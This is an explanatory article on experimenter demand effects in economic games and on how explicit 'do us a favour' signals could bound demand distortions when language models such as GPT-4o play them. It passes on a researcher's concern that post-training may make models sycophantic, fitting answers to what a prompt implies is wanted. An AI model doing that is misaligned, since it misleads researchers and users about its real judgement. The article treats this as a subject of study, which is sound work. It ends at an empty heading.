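# How far language models follow a researcher's implied wishes in economic games: explicit demand signals as a test

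## What is a demand signal, and why give one to a language model?

In an economics experiment, participants make choices under a researcher's rules, usually for small amounts of real money. An experimenter demand effect is a change in participants' behaviour caused by their beliefs about what the researcher wants or expects. Experimental economists regard it as a standard threat to their results. They can check for it by adding a demand signal, a sentence in the instructions that states which choice the researcher hopes for or expects. Researchers now run the same experiments on large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, and demand effects could also affect those results.

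In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o a hypothetical 100 dollars to divide with another player, who had no say in the division. The model consistently gave 50. It may have been following a norm of fairness. It may have been trying to maximize its own payoff and failed, since it could keep whatever it did not give away and would have earned the most by giving nothing. Or it may have produced the answer the researcher seemed to want, judging from the prompt.

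Incompetence is the least likely of these for GPT-4o. When Wang and colleagues gave the model an offer it could refuse, it was willing to accept as little as one dollar out of a hundred in all 100 runs, which is close to what a pure money-maximiser would do. In a separate set of budgeting tasks, its choices scored between 0.994 and 1 on an index of consistency, where 1 means that some stable set of preferences could explain every choice. People score between 0.86 and 0.98 on comparable tasks. A model with those scores is not choosing at random, although the index does not measure selfishness. The one-dollar threshold also fits poorly with the fairness account, because a player who insisted on equal shares would turn down such an offer, though a simple altruist would accept it.

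Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models a similar choice, using ten neutral wordings and repeating each ten times. Most models centred on an even split, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When models departed from the even split, they mostly gave away more than half, which a norm of equal division does not predict. Grok, Gemini and Llama did this often. Einwiller and colleagues list possible causes including biases from training, a lack of self-interest, and fairness as a safe answer, but concede that these are hard to separate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that a small Llama model gave 46.4% under a neutral prompt. They point out that one cannot tell from such a figure whether the model has learned a general pattern of social choice or is reacting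 to cues in that setting.

Even when the players are people, explanations of such gifts tend to leave out the researcher. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) attributes them to the usual motives of altruism, fairness norms and concern for one's self-image. Yet some economists have argued that the giving is largely an artefact of the laboratory. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) recount in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* that List and Bardsley each showed people give far less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player. Adding an option that few would think of themselves seems to change what the task is about.

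### Pleasing the researcher and working out the task

In *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (2010), the economist Daniel Zizzo traced demand effects to cues about what counts as appropriate behaviour, and distinguished two ways these cues can work. In social demand, the participant senses what the researcher would like and does it to please them. In purely cognitive demand, the participant faces an unfamiliar task and uses whatever cues are available to work out what a sensible response would be, even without any wish to please.

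An experiment with a paper shredder suggests that cues can lead people to destroy things they value. Fleming and Zizzo (2014), in *A simple stress test of experimenter demand effects*, gave each of 64 participants six café coupons worth 50 pence each and six blank slips of paper, and told them to shred six items. Participants could keep all the coupons by shredding only the blanks. About one in three shredded some coupons, even though participants valued them at roughly their face value. In a second task participants could hand cash back to the experimenters, and those who returned more cash also tended to shred more coupons. Kindness to the experimenters could explain the returned cash but not the shredding, because the experimenters gained nothing from it. It seems more likely that participants, having just read that they must decide how many coupons to destroy, thought that destroying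 a few was the appropriate thing to do in that setting.

There was also some sign of social pressure. Fleming and Zizzo told about half the participants what people in a pilot session had done, and in that group those who scored higher on a questionnaire about socially desirable behaviour shredded more. There was no clear link among participants who weren't given this information. The sample is small, but the result suggests that both routes can operate in a single, very simple experiment.

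*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only social demand, in which participants distort their behaviour in a misguided attempt to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis. The paper concludes that, in experiments with people, good design normally deals with the problem and its likely impact is limited. The broader definition is more useful for a language model, because we can ask whether cues about the researcher's aims change its answers without first settling whether it wants to please anyone. "Belief" can likewise mean just information about those aims, drawn from the prompt, that alters the choice.

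Zizzo argues that a demand effect usually threatens a finding only when it pushes behaviour in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a researcher predicts that people will let others pay for a shared project. Participants who guess this may play more selfishly, and the data will then seem to confirm the prediction. If the cues instead encouraged generosity and participants still contributed little, the finding would be more convincing. Similarly, cues in a prompt that favour generosity undermine a claim that models are fair, but not a claim that they exploit their partners.

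When researchers compare two versions of an experiment, a demand effect of equal size in both cancels out, but the sizes may differ. De Quidt and colleagues imagine a participant who, if she ignored what the experimenter might want, would give 4 dollars out of 10 whether or not the recipient knew she was making a choice. If she is told that the recipient knows, she infers that the experimenter hopes for generosity and gives 5. If she is told that the recipient does not know, she infers the opposite and gives nothing. The experimenter records a five-dollar effect of the recipient's knowledge when the true effect is zero. Economists call the pressure that a participant infers from the ordinary instructions latent demand, and nobody can observe it directly.

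### Why models sharpen the problem

After learning to predict text, a commercial model goes through post-training, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and is meant to be helpful. In a common form of this training, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Wang and colleagues warn that too much of this training may lead a model to fit its output to what the prompt suggests is wanted instead of reasoning about the task, and they compare the result to the experimenter effect. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to match the views or wishes of the person it is talking to, is the better-known form of this concern.

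Some indirect evidence suggests that post-training affects choices in these games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies behave much alike in competitive games and very differently in cooperative ones. Four Anthropic models cooperated at rates between 69.0% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models in the comparison cooperated at rates between 1.5% and 6.3%. If companies train on broadly similar text, post-training probably explains a good deal of gaps that large. We can't tell from these results whether post-training instilled a norm of cooperation or a tendency to give the answer that seems wanted.

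Economists usually counter demand effects by paying participants according to their choices, so that humouring the researcher can lose them money. A language model receives no money. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies of language models and found that four described a hypothetical payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks or conditions. In their own budgeting tasks, hypothetical incentives made no substantial difference to how consistently the models chose. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) does not convert points into even hypothetical money, on the ground that a model needs no incentive to play. This saves money, but the payoff and any hint about the researcher's hopes then both reach the model as words in a prompt, and nothing outside the text makes the payoff count for more.

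A model may also have been trained on the original studies. Few human participants know what economists have found in the game they are about to play, but a model's training data, drawn from a large share of the public internet, probably includes the instructions, results and textbook commentary. The prisoner's dilemma study therefore withheld the game's name, mentioned no prison, and labelled the two choices blue and yellow. This was sensible, but a model could still recognise the well-known pattern of payoffs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer format matters too, because a list of options may prompt a model to recall its training text or let it infer the purpose of the study. When they replaced open-ended answers with a list of 21 options, the answers changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. This shows how much a detail with little economic meaning can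 affect the answers, though it doesn't by itself prove that demand caused the change.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the rules economists use to get truthful answers from people, including the rule to minimise demand effects, may apply only weakly to models, because a model samples its output from learned probabilities and makes no subjective decision. This is a fair objection to worries about social demand, but a much weaker one for cognitive demand. A model continues text based on everything in the prompt, so it is, if anything, unusually well placed to pick up cues about what the task is for.

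### The games

Each of the games that follow has a simple benchmark, the choice of a player who cares only about money.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who must accept the result. The self-interested choice is to give nothing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) attributes human giving to the psychological discomfort of breaking a norm of equal division, which grows with the size of the departure and with the person's propensity to follow rules. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. People offer about 40% on average, but a generous offer may only be a way to avoid rejection. In the trust game, the first player sends part of a sum to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (typically by three), and the second player decides how much to return. People send about half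 and return about 37% of the multiplied amount.

In the public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a project they all share. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, each of four players receives 20 dollars, and every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each of the four. A contributor loses 50 cents on each dollar, while the group gains a dollar. Each player ends with 40 dollars if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives. The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players and two choices. In the prisoner's dilemma study, players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet people cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once.

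In a second-price auction, bidders submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so her best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to her. If the researcher tells her that value, the researcher can easily see when her bid differs from it.

### Pushing openly in both directions

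Researchers cannot observe latent demand, so de Quidt and colleagues proposed creating demand on purpose and measuring its effect. In an effort task, one group of participants read that they would "do us a favor" by working more than usual, and another group read the same request for less work. The first request is a positive signal and the second is a negative signal. Both are strong signals because they ask for the choice as a favour. A weak signal only states what the researcher expects of people who read the instructions. The sensitivity of a choice is the difference between average behaviour under the positive signal and under the negative signal. A no-signal condition, with only the ordinary instructions, provides the comparison.

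One set of prompts would ask the model that gave away 50 dollars to give more than it normally would, as a favour, and another set would ask it to give less. If it gave 52 dollars under the first and 48 under the second, a faint hint in the ordinary instructions is unlikely to have moved the original gift by fifty dollars, since an open request moved it by only two. If it gave 90 and 10, the original 50 might still reflect a norm of fairness, but it would be poor evidence of one, because the amount the model gives would vary widely with what the researcher appears to want. The test needs both requests because a model that gives more when asked to might simply be generous when reminded of generosity. Only the request to give less can show whether it would drop the even split just as readily.

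No published study seems to have run this two-sided design on language models. Several have given models explicit instructions, either direct orders or assigned roles. Zhang and colleagues told Llama to act as a generous or a selfish decision-maker, and the prisoner's dilemma study told its models to maximise their payoff. Such prompts show that a model can play the part it is given. With a demand signal, the model learns only what the researcher wishes and is still free to choose. A model that follows orders faithfully might still give 50 dollars when it learns that the researcher was hoping for 20.

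## How do two opposite signals put limits on the distortion?

De Quidt and colleagues turned the comparison of opposite signals into a procedure with stated assumptions. The procedure gives a range that would contain average behaviour if participants ignored the researcher's wishes.

### The wording

The researchers added one sentence to the end of the instructions. Strong signals always began "You will do us a favor if you", and in the dictator game the sentence continued "give more to the other participant than you normally would". Weak signals began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will", followed in the dictator game by "give more to the other participant than they normally would". Negative signals used "less" instead of "more". In two-player games, the researchers did not tell participants what signal the other player had read.

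The strong wording comes from a 1985 bargaining experiment in which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour by maximising their winnings. Critics later objected that the sentence could itself create a demand effect. De Quidt and colleagues borrowed it because they wanted to create that effect.

The weak wording lets researchers truthfully tell one group that they expect large gifts and another that they expect small ones, even though both groups play the same game. It refers to "these instructions", which include the signal itself, and the researchers did expect people who read the positive signal to give more. Honesty also matters to the method because participants who are used to deception may disregard the signals, and the limits are worthless if nobody believes the signals.

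### What the participant weighs

De Quidt and colleagues use ζ (zeta) for everything about the experiment that bears on the choice, including the rules, the wording, the stakes and the kind of person taking part. The participant chooses an action a, such as the amount to give, and v(a, ζ) is the value he places on its ordinary consequences. This value has a single peak, at the action a(ζ), which he would choose with no thought of pleasing the researcher. They call this the natural action. It need not be selfish, since someone who likes equal shares would naturally give half.

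The participant also forms a belief about what the researcher wants. Let h be 1 if she wants a high action and −1 if she wants a low one. His belief, E[h | ζ], then runs from −1, when he is sure that she wants a low action, through 0, when he has no idea, to 1. The symbol φ (phi) measures how much he cares about conforming, whether from kindness, conformity or hope of a reward. He chooses the action that maximises

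U(a, ζ) = v(a, ζ) + a · φ(ζ) · E[h | ζ]

At the best choice, a slightly higher action brings no further gain, so the slope of v and the pull of the researcher's wishes must cancel out:

v₁(aᴸ, ζ) + φ(ζ) · E[h | ζ] = 0

Here v₁ is the slope of v as the action increases, and aᴸ is the action the researcher observes in the no-signal condition. If the participant has no idea what she wants, or doesn't care, the second term is zero and he takes the natural action. If he cares and thinks she wants generosity, the second term is positive, so he goes past the peak of v and gives more than he naturally would. The gap aᴸ(ζ) − a(ζ) is the latent demand effect.

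To see what a signal does, suppose that the ordinary instructions contain a hint, hᴸ, which points up (1) or down (−1). The participant thinks that the hint is correct with probability pᴸ and otherwise pure noise, so his belief is hᴸpᴸ. The researcher's explicit signal is hᵀ, and pᵀ is the corresponding probability for it. When he has both, Bayes' rule gives

E[h | hᵀ, hᴸ] = (hᴸpᴸ + hᵀpᵀ) / (1 + hᴸpᴸhᵀpᵀ)

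Suppose the instructions hint at generosity with pᴸ = 0.4, and pᵀ is 0.6. After the positive signal the participant's belief is 1.0/1.24, or 0.81. After the negative signal it is −0.2/0.76, or −0.26. In the first case he thinks that the researcher wants a large gift, and gives more than he naturally would. In the second he thinks that she wants a small one, and gives less. The natural action corresponds to a belief of zero, so it must lie between the two:

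a⁻(ζ) ≤ a(ζ) ≤ a⁺(ζ)

where a⁻ and a⁺ are the actions under the negative and positive signals. If this holds for every participant, it holds for the averages. It also works for choices with only two options, such as cooperating or defecting, if a stands for the probability of choosing one of them.

### An invented example

Suppose participants in a dictator game with 100 dollars give an average of 20 dollars under the negative signal, 40 with no signal and 55 under the positive signal. The sensitivity is 35 dollars, the difference between the averages under the two signals. If the assumptions hold, the average natural gift lies within the bounds of 20 and 55 dollars, so a researcher can reject the idea that people gave only because they thought she wanted them to.

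She can't tell whether latent demand raised or lowered the gifts. It raised them by 20 dollars if the natural average is 20, but lowered them by 15 if the natural average is 55. De Quidt and colleagues use the sensitivity, here 35 dollars, as a looser upper limit on the size of the latent demand effect. A researcher can calculate this limit without running a no-signal condition.

Recruiting more people would make the two averages more precise but would not shrink the 35-dollar gap between them. If each average has a standard error of 2 dollars, a 95% confidence interval for the natural average runs from about 16.7 to 58.3 dollars. The calculation extends each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, because the true value can't be close to both ends at once. When the signals hardly move anyone and the two ends nearly meet, the true value can be close to both, so the researcher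 should use 1.96, as de Quidt and colleagues explain in a corrected online appendix.

The bounds widen as pᵀ rises, so weaker signals give narrower bounds but run more risk of missing the natural action. The best signal would be exactly as convincing as the hint in the ordinary instructions, but nobody can observe how convincing that hint is. De Quidt and colleagues think that weak signals are enough for most studies, since an open statement of what the researcher expects probably outweighs anything participants pick up from the design. This is plausible for a neutrally worded game, but less so for one whose instructions dwell on kindness.

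Researchers often tell participants that there are no right or wrong answers, which amounts to asking for the natural action. De Quidt and colleagues show that this usually moves behaviour only part of the way there, because participants still give some weight to the original hint, so bounds are still needed. But the direction of the movement shows whether latent demand was raising or lowering the behaviour. If such a sentence lowered the average gift from 40 to 36 dollars, latent demand must have been raising it, and the natural average would lie between 20 and 36 dollars.

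### How the bounds can fail

The paper's first assumption, Monotonicity, is that a positive signal does not lower the action and a negative signal does not raise it. In the model, this is true whenever φ is zero or more. A participant with a negative φ is a defier, who prefers to go against the researcher's wishes. If every participant were a defier, the group asked to give more might give 20 dollars and the group asked to give less might give 55, so the intended upper bound would be below the lower one. A researcher would notice this at once, and with a no-signal condition she can also check that its average lies between the other two.

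The second assumption, which the paper calls Bounding, is more worrying because the researcher can't check it directly. It requires the natural action to lie between the two signalled actions. If nobody is a defier, this means pᵀ must be at least as large as pᴸ. Suppose pᴸ is 0.475 and pᵀ is only 0.30. The negative signal then lowers the participant's belief from 0.475 to about 0.20, which is still above zero, so even people who have just been asked to give less will give more than they naturally would. If gifts rise by 74 dollars as belief goes from 0 to 1, a group whose natural average is 5 dollars would give almost exactly 20 dollars after the negative signal, 40 with no signal and 55 after the positive signal. These averages are in the right order, so nothing looks wrong, but the true value is 15 dollars below the bottom of the range.

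De Quidt and colleagues could support this assumption only indirectly. They compared the effects of their signals with those of earlier changes to the dictator game that may have altered demand, such as hiding participants' identities from the experimenter. Their weak signals had effects close to the average of these earlier effects, and their strong signals had larger effects. But anonymity can also change giving directly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

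Both assumptions also require the signal to leave the rest of the experiment unchanged. If the extra sentence changes what people think the game is about, it changes the natural action itself, and the two averages no longer bound a single quantity. This is a particular concern with language models, because one added sentence may change how they interpret the whole prompt. De Quidt and colleagues show that if the sentence only makes the researcher's aim seem more important, the bounds widen but remain valid.

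The method can still work with a few defiers. In the simplest case, in which everyone has the same beliefs after each signal and responds in proportion to them, the bounds hold as long as φ is not negative on average. They can fail when defiers and compliers read the ordinary instructions differently. De Quidt and colleagues give an example, converted here into dollars. Everyone's natural gift is 30 dollars, and certainty about the researcher's wishes would move anyone's gift by 30 dollars. Two thirds of participants are compliers who suspect that she wants generosity, with a belief of 0.5. The rest are defiers who suspect that she wants the opposite, with a belief of −0.5. Compliers give more to please her and defiers give more to spite her, so both groups give 45 dollars.

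When signals with pᵀ = 0.5 are added, the positive signal raises the compliers' gift to 54 and cancels the defiers' suspicion, returning their gift to 30, so the average is 46. The negative signal returns the compliers' gift to 30 and raises the defiers' to 54, so the average is 38. The bounds are therefore 38 to 46, which exclude the true value of 30. The no-signal average of 45 lies between them, so the check on Monotonicity would not have detected a problem.

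If the signals are strong enough that participants believe them completely, the averages become 40 under the positive signal and 20 under the negative, and the bounds contain 30 again. The no-signal average of 45 now lies outside the bounds, which is a sign of defiers but doesn't prove that the bounds are wrong. A more direct way to find defiers is to have the same people play first without a signal and then with one. De Quidt and colleagues did this and classed only about 5% of participants as defiers.

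### From averages to differences

Experimenters are often more interested in how behaviour differs between two conditions than in the average for either one. Suppose the invented game has a second condition, in which participants learn the recipient's first name, and they give 30 dollars under the negative signal and 62 under the positive. The natural gift in the second condition minus that in the first is smallest if the second is at the bottom of its range and the first is at the top, which gives 30 − 55 = −25. It is largest if the second is at the top and the first is at the bottom, which gives 62 − 20 = 42. With ζ₀ for the first condition and ζ₁ for the second, the lower limit is a⁻(ζ₁) − a⁺(ζ₀) and the upper limit is a⁺(ζ₁) − a⁻(ζ₀).

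This range is 67 dollars wide, the sum of the two sensitivities, and it includes zero, so the researcher can't say whether knowing the name makes people more generous or less. But the effect would reach either extreme only if latent demand pushed in opposite directions in the two conditions, and about as strongly as an open request. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested this worst case by imagining an ill-intentioned researcher who gives one condition a strong positive signal and the other a strong negative one. They found no evidence that such a researcher could erase or reverse four classic effects.

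By making stronger assumptions, a researcher can get a much narrower answer from comparing groups that read the same signal. The difference between conditions is 62 − 55 = 7 dollars with the positive signal and 30 − 20 = 10 dollars with the negative signal. If participants believe the signals completely (pᵀ = 1), people who read the same signal hold the same belief about the researcher's wishes, whatever the ordinary instructions hinted, so differences in belief can't explain the remaining 7 or 10 dollars.

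People in one condition may still respond more strongly than people in the other to the same belief. De Quidt and colleagues deal with this by treating the response as roughly a straight line near the natural action:

a*(ζ, hᵀ) ≈ a(ζ) + β(ζ) · E[h | hᵀ, hᴸ]

where a* is the action that the participant takes and β is the strength of the response. With full belief, the positive signal adds β to the natural action and the negative signal subtracts it. The sensitivity is therefore twice β, and the natural action is at the midpoint of the bounds. In the example β is 17.5 dollars in the first condition and 16 in the second, the midpoints are 37.5 and 46, and the estimated difference is 8.5 dollars. The first midpoint also implies that latent demand raised the original gift of 40 by only 2.5 dollars.

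That is much more precise than the range of −25 to 42 it comes from, but it depends on people responding as strongly to a request for less as to a request for more. This is doubtful in a dictator game, because someone who already gives nothing can't give less. De Quidt and colleagues consider full belief reasonable for strong signals but not for weak ones. When they applied these methods to the effect of pay in a typing task, every estimate was within 10% of the one from an ordinary comparison without signals.

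Weak signals can still reduce the distortion when both conditions receive the same one. If the ordinary instructions push beliefs to 0.5 in one condition and −0.5 in the other, a positive signal with pᵀ = 0.6 changes them to 0.85 and 0.14, so the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.7. The gap also shrinks if both sets of instructions hint in the same direction and the signal agrees with them. If the signal contradicts both, it may widen the gap, even when it is strong enough for the bounds to hold. With beliefs of 0.5 and 0.1, a negative signal with pᵀ = 0.5 widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.42. Someone who doesn't know which way the hints point would do better to report two estimates, one with the positive signal in both conditions and one with the negative signal in both.

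In the 2017 version of the paper, de Quidt and colleagues also showed a shortcut that uses sensitivity alone. If latent demand pushes in the same direction in both conditions and the two sensitivities are equal, the plain difference between the no-signal averages is correct. The result needs a third assumption, Monotone Sensitivity, that a larger latent demand effect always goes with a larger sensitivity. This is reasonable when the conditions differ only in how much participants care about pleasing the researcher, or in how closely they read.

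When conditions differ in what they hint, the one with the larger sensitivity can have the smaller latent demand effect. Suppose the signals have pᵀ = 0.6 and people's gifts change by 20 dollars as belief goes from 0 to 1. With no hint in the instructions, the latent demand effect is zero and the sensitivity is 24 dollars. With a hint of pᴸ = 0.5, the latent demand effect is 10 dollars but the sensitivity is only about 20, because people who already have a view learn little from a signal that confirms it. Two wordings of the same game are likely to differ in this way, so a researcher shouldn't infer from their sensitivities which wording creates more latent demand.

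### Putting a price on pleasing the researcher

For the typing task, de Quidt and colleagues went on to estimate φ in money. Participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scored a point for each pair, and earned 0, 1 or 4 cents per 100 points. The researchers assumed that a participant chooses effort a to maximise

U(a, ζ) = (s + ζ + φ · E[h | hᵀ, hᴸ]) · a − c(a)

where ζ is now simply the rate of pay, s is the participant's own motivation to do the task, and c(a) is the cost of effort. The wish to please enters the formula in the same way as pay, so φ comes out in cents. The estimates were between about 0.2 and 0.3 cents per 100 points. At the lower figure, going from having no idea what the researcher wants to being certain that she wants hard work raises effort as much as a fifth of a cent in extra pay, or 20% on top of the one-cent rate.

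Bounds can't provide this kind of exchange rate, which also lets a researcher predict how hard people would work at a given rate of pay if they ignored her wishes. But the estimate assumes that the cost of effort has a particular shape, that participants fully believe the strong signals, and that φ is the same at every rate of pay. The most flexible version has seven unknowns and seven groups of participants, so no data are left over to test whether the formula fits.

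In principle, the same calculation can also estimate latent demand, by comparing effort in the no-signal groups with the effort the formula predicts at a belief of zero. Most of these estimates were negative, which would mean the ordinary instructions discouraged effort, but they were very imprecise. At the four-cent rate, the estimated belief was about −6.5, although a belief can't go below −1. De Quidt and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, since they had used signals only at the two lower rates of pay.

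## How far do people move when told what the researcher wants?

Between May 2016 and May 2017, de Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. Roughly 16,000 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small jobs for pay, and the rest from a panel that resembled the US population. Some played the dictator game, one role in the ultimatum or trust game, or a game that measures lying. Others did the typing task, with or without pay for their score, or chose between money today and up to 20% more in a week. In two investment tasks, participants could put part of a dollar into a project that might triple it. The researchers stated the odds in only one of these tasks. Outside the typing task, most participants had about a dollar at stake.

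The gap between the positive-signal and negative-signal groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations with weak signals and about 0.6 with strong ones. A standard deviation measures how widely individual choices vary. The average of 0.13 in the abstract of de Quidt and colleagues' published article covers only the weak signals.

In the dictator game, people gave 32 cents of their dollar after the weak negative signal and 38 cents after the weak positive one. They gave 25 cents after the strong negative signal and 43 cents after the strong positive one. Scaled to the 100 dollars that GPT-4o divided in the study by Wang and colleagues, the gaps between the negative and positive signals would be about 6 dollars for the weak pair and 18 dollars for the strong pair.

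The table shows the average choices of MTurk participants, excluding the hypothetical versions of the tasks. Choices are on the researchers' scale. In the dictator game this is the share of the dollar given away, and in the typing task it is the score divided by 4,000.

| Task | Weak: less / more | Weak gap (SD) | Strong: less / more | Strong gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money later instead of today | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.35 |
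| Investment, known odds | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Investment, unknown odds | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Typing, unpaid | 0.34 / 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Typing, 1 cent per 100 points | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Lying | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.51 / 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Dictator game | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Ultimatum game, first player | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.68 |
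| Ultimatum game, second player | 0.36 / 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Trust game, first player | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.35 / 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Trust game, second player | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.47 | 1.06 |

Only the dictator and the second players in the ultimatum and trust games have weak gaps that are clearly different from zero. In all three roles, one player decides what another gets, and nobody can respond. A dictator doesn't have to worry about rejection, as the first player in the ultimatum game does, so the researcher's wishes may have more influence.

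The 2017 version of the paper reported the same seven experiments but led with the strong signals, which produced gaps from about 0.25 standard deviations for paid typing to 1 for second players in the trust game. In that version, de Quidt and colleagues concluded that demand could cause significant bias. In the published article, they lead with the weak signals and conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest. The two conclusions are compatible because strong signals show how far people will go when asked openly, while weak signals are probably closer to what people could pick up from an ordinary experiment.

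The earlier dictator-game studies that de Quidt and colleagues used for comparison support that second reading. People gave 17% less after the weak negative signal than after the weak positive one, and 42% less when the signals were strong. In Sierra Leone, people gave 16% less when no white foreigner was present than when one was. Across the Sierra Leone study and four that varied anonymity, giving fell by about 21% on average, but individual results ranged from a 61% reduction to a 22% increase.

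Effects measured in standard deviations can mislead when choices vary more in one task than in another. In the trust game, strong signals moved second and first players by nearly the same amount on the raw scale, 0.181 and 0.185. In standard deviations, the effect on second players looks almost twice as large, at 1.06 against 0.56, because their choices were less spread out. Raw amounts are the safer measure for a model such as GPT-4o, which repeatedly gave the same 50 dollars.

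### Who moved, and in which direction

Without a signal, dictators in the strong-signal experiment gave 28 cents. Asking them to give more raised this by 15 cents, while asking them to give less lowered it by only 3. In the choice between money now and money later, asking participants to take more later had almost no effect, while asking them to take less later had a large one. Both patterns probably come from the limits of the scale, since dictators who already give nothing cannot give less, and participants who already put off most of the money can put off little more.

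Weak signals moved people so little that chance could reverse the expected effect. In the investment task with known odds, people invested 54 cents with no signal and 52 cents after the positive signal. Unpaid typists worked very slightly less after reading that the researchers expected them to work harder. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Of the 999 people who played the dictator game or the investment task first without a signal and then with a strong one, about 65% moved in the requested direction, by varying amounts, and about 30% did not move at all. In the dictator game, 179 of the 265 people asked to give more did so, while 122 of the 234 asked to give less gave less. The gap between the two requests was 0.79 standard deviations, close to the 0.75 that the researchers found when different people read each version.

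### Stakes and attention

In the typing task, participants responded much less to the researcher's request when they were paid for their score. Unpaid participants scored about 1,020 points when asked to work less hard and 1,620 when asked to work harder. Participants paid one cent per 100 points scored about 1,800 and 1,970 after the same requests. In standard deviations, the unpaid gap was about 3.5 times the paid gap.

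The researchers could still conclude that pay increases effort. In an ordinary comparison, the estimated effect of the one-cent rate was 541 extra points. The bounds on that effect were 530 to 588 points with weak signals and 177 to 949 with strong ones.

In other tasks, however, real money made no clear difference. De Quidt and colleagues had some participants play the dictator game and the investment task for real money and others play hypothetically. They did the same for the choice between money now and money later, using strong signals. On average, the two groups responded to the signals almost equally. The researchers suggest that a dollar may be too little to matter, or that people who receive money feel more obliged to return the kindness. The result gives little support to the idea that imaginary payoffs alone make people much easier to influence.

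Participants took an attention check, a paragraph that seemed to ask for their favourite news sources but contained an instruction to tick two particular boxes. In the representative panel, about 65% missed the instruction, and those who passed responded significantly more to the signals, as expected. Only 10% of MTurk participants missed it, too few for a precise comparison. Someone who skims past a signal can't act on it, so the average for an inattentive group understates how far careful readers move.

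On MTurk, women responded more than men to strong signals, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but not reliably more to weak ones. The representative panel responded about as much as the MTurk workers did, although MTurk workers depend on good ratings from the people who hire them and so might have been unusually eager to please.

### Opposite favours on the two sides of a comparison

A moderate shift in an average may still leave the difference between two conditions intact. Winichakul and colleagues recruited 236 undergraduates from a Pittsburgh laboratory's subject pool, 756 MTurk workers and 732 people from Prolific, another website for online studies, for a worst-case test with opposite strong signals. They asked participants, as a favour, to take a "higher" or "lower" action than they normally would. The students saw this request in red and heard it in the recorded instructions.

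The first comparison concerned people's tendency to overvalue long shots and undervalue likely wins. The students would pay $1.87 on average for a one-in-ten chance of $10, which is worth $1 on average, but only $6.33 for a nine-in-ten chance, which is worth $9. This pattern held even when the researchers asked for the opposite. Students asked to go lower still offered $1.74 for the long shot, and students asked to go higher offered only $6.11 for the likely win.

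People also usually want more money to sell something than they would pay to buy it. For the long shot, this gap was about $1.29, and opposite signals reduced it to 93 cents, still clearly above zero. For the likelier lottery, the gap rose from 62 cents to $1.38, even though the signals were meant to shrink it. That rise may well be due to chance, since the study had little statistical power for this lottery.

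In the third comparison, students divided $20 between themselves and a food bank. The food bank received $8.92 on average without matching and $17.54 when the researchers added a dollar for every dollar given. Opposite signals cut the difference from $8.62 to $6.20, which was again far too large to be explained by chance.

The researchers chose the fourth comparison because they expected it to show no difference. It tested whether people are more impatient when the earlier of two payments comes today instead of tomorrow, and earlier studies with money had found that they are not. Opposite signals produced no significant difference among the students but did in both online samples. The online participants were somewhat more responsive, and their larger numbers made small shifts easier to detect. A demand effect too weak to cancel a real difference can therefore still create a false one, especially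 in a large study.

The students showed a trace of the same problem. Matching did not change how much of their own money they gave. When the researchers set the signals against matching, that amount appeared to fall by $1.86, although the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.074).

These participants moved much less than those of de Quidt and colleagues. Compared with no signal, the positive request raised choices by 0.15 standard deviations on MTurk and 0.10 on Prolific, and the negative request lowered them by 0.08 and 0.10. The gap between the two requests was about 0.2 standard deviations, a third of the average that de Quidt and colleagues found for strong signals. Among the students, the positive request raised choices by 0.10, which was only marginally significant, and the negative request did not detectably lower them.

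Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to changes in MTurk's workforce by the end of 2020, their design, or their stricter quality controls. The wording may also have contributed, because "take a higher action" is vaguer than "give more to the other participant". Only two of their eight decisions affected anyone else's income, and de Quidt and colleagues had found some of their largest shifts in decisions of that kind. The effect therefore seems to vary, and the figure of 0.6 is best read as what a clear, specific request can achieve.

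### Knowing the hypothesis and acting on it

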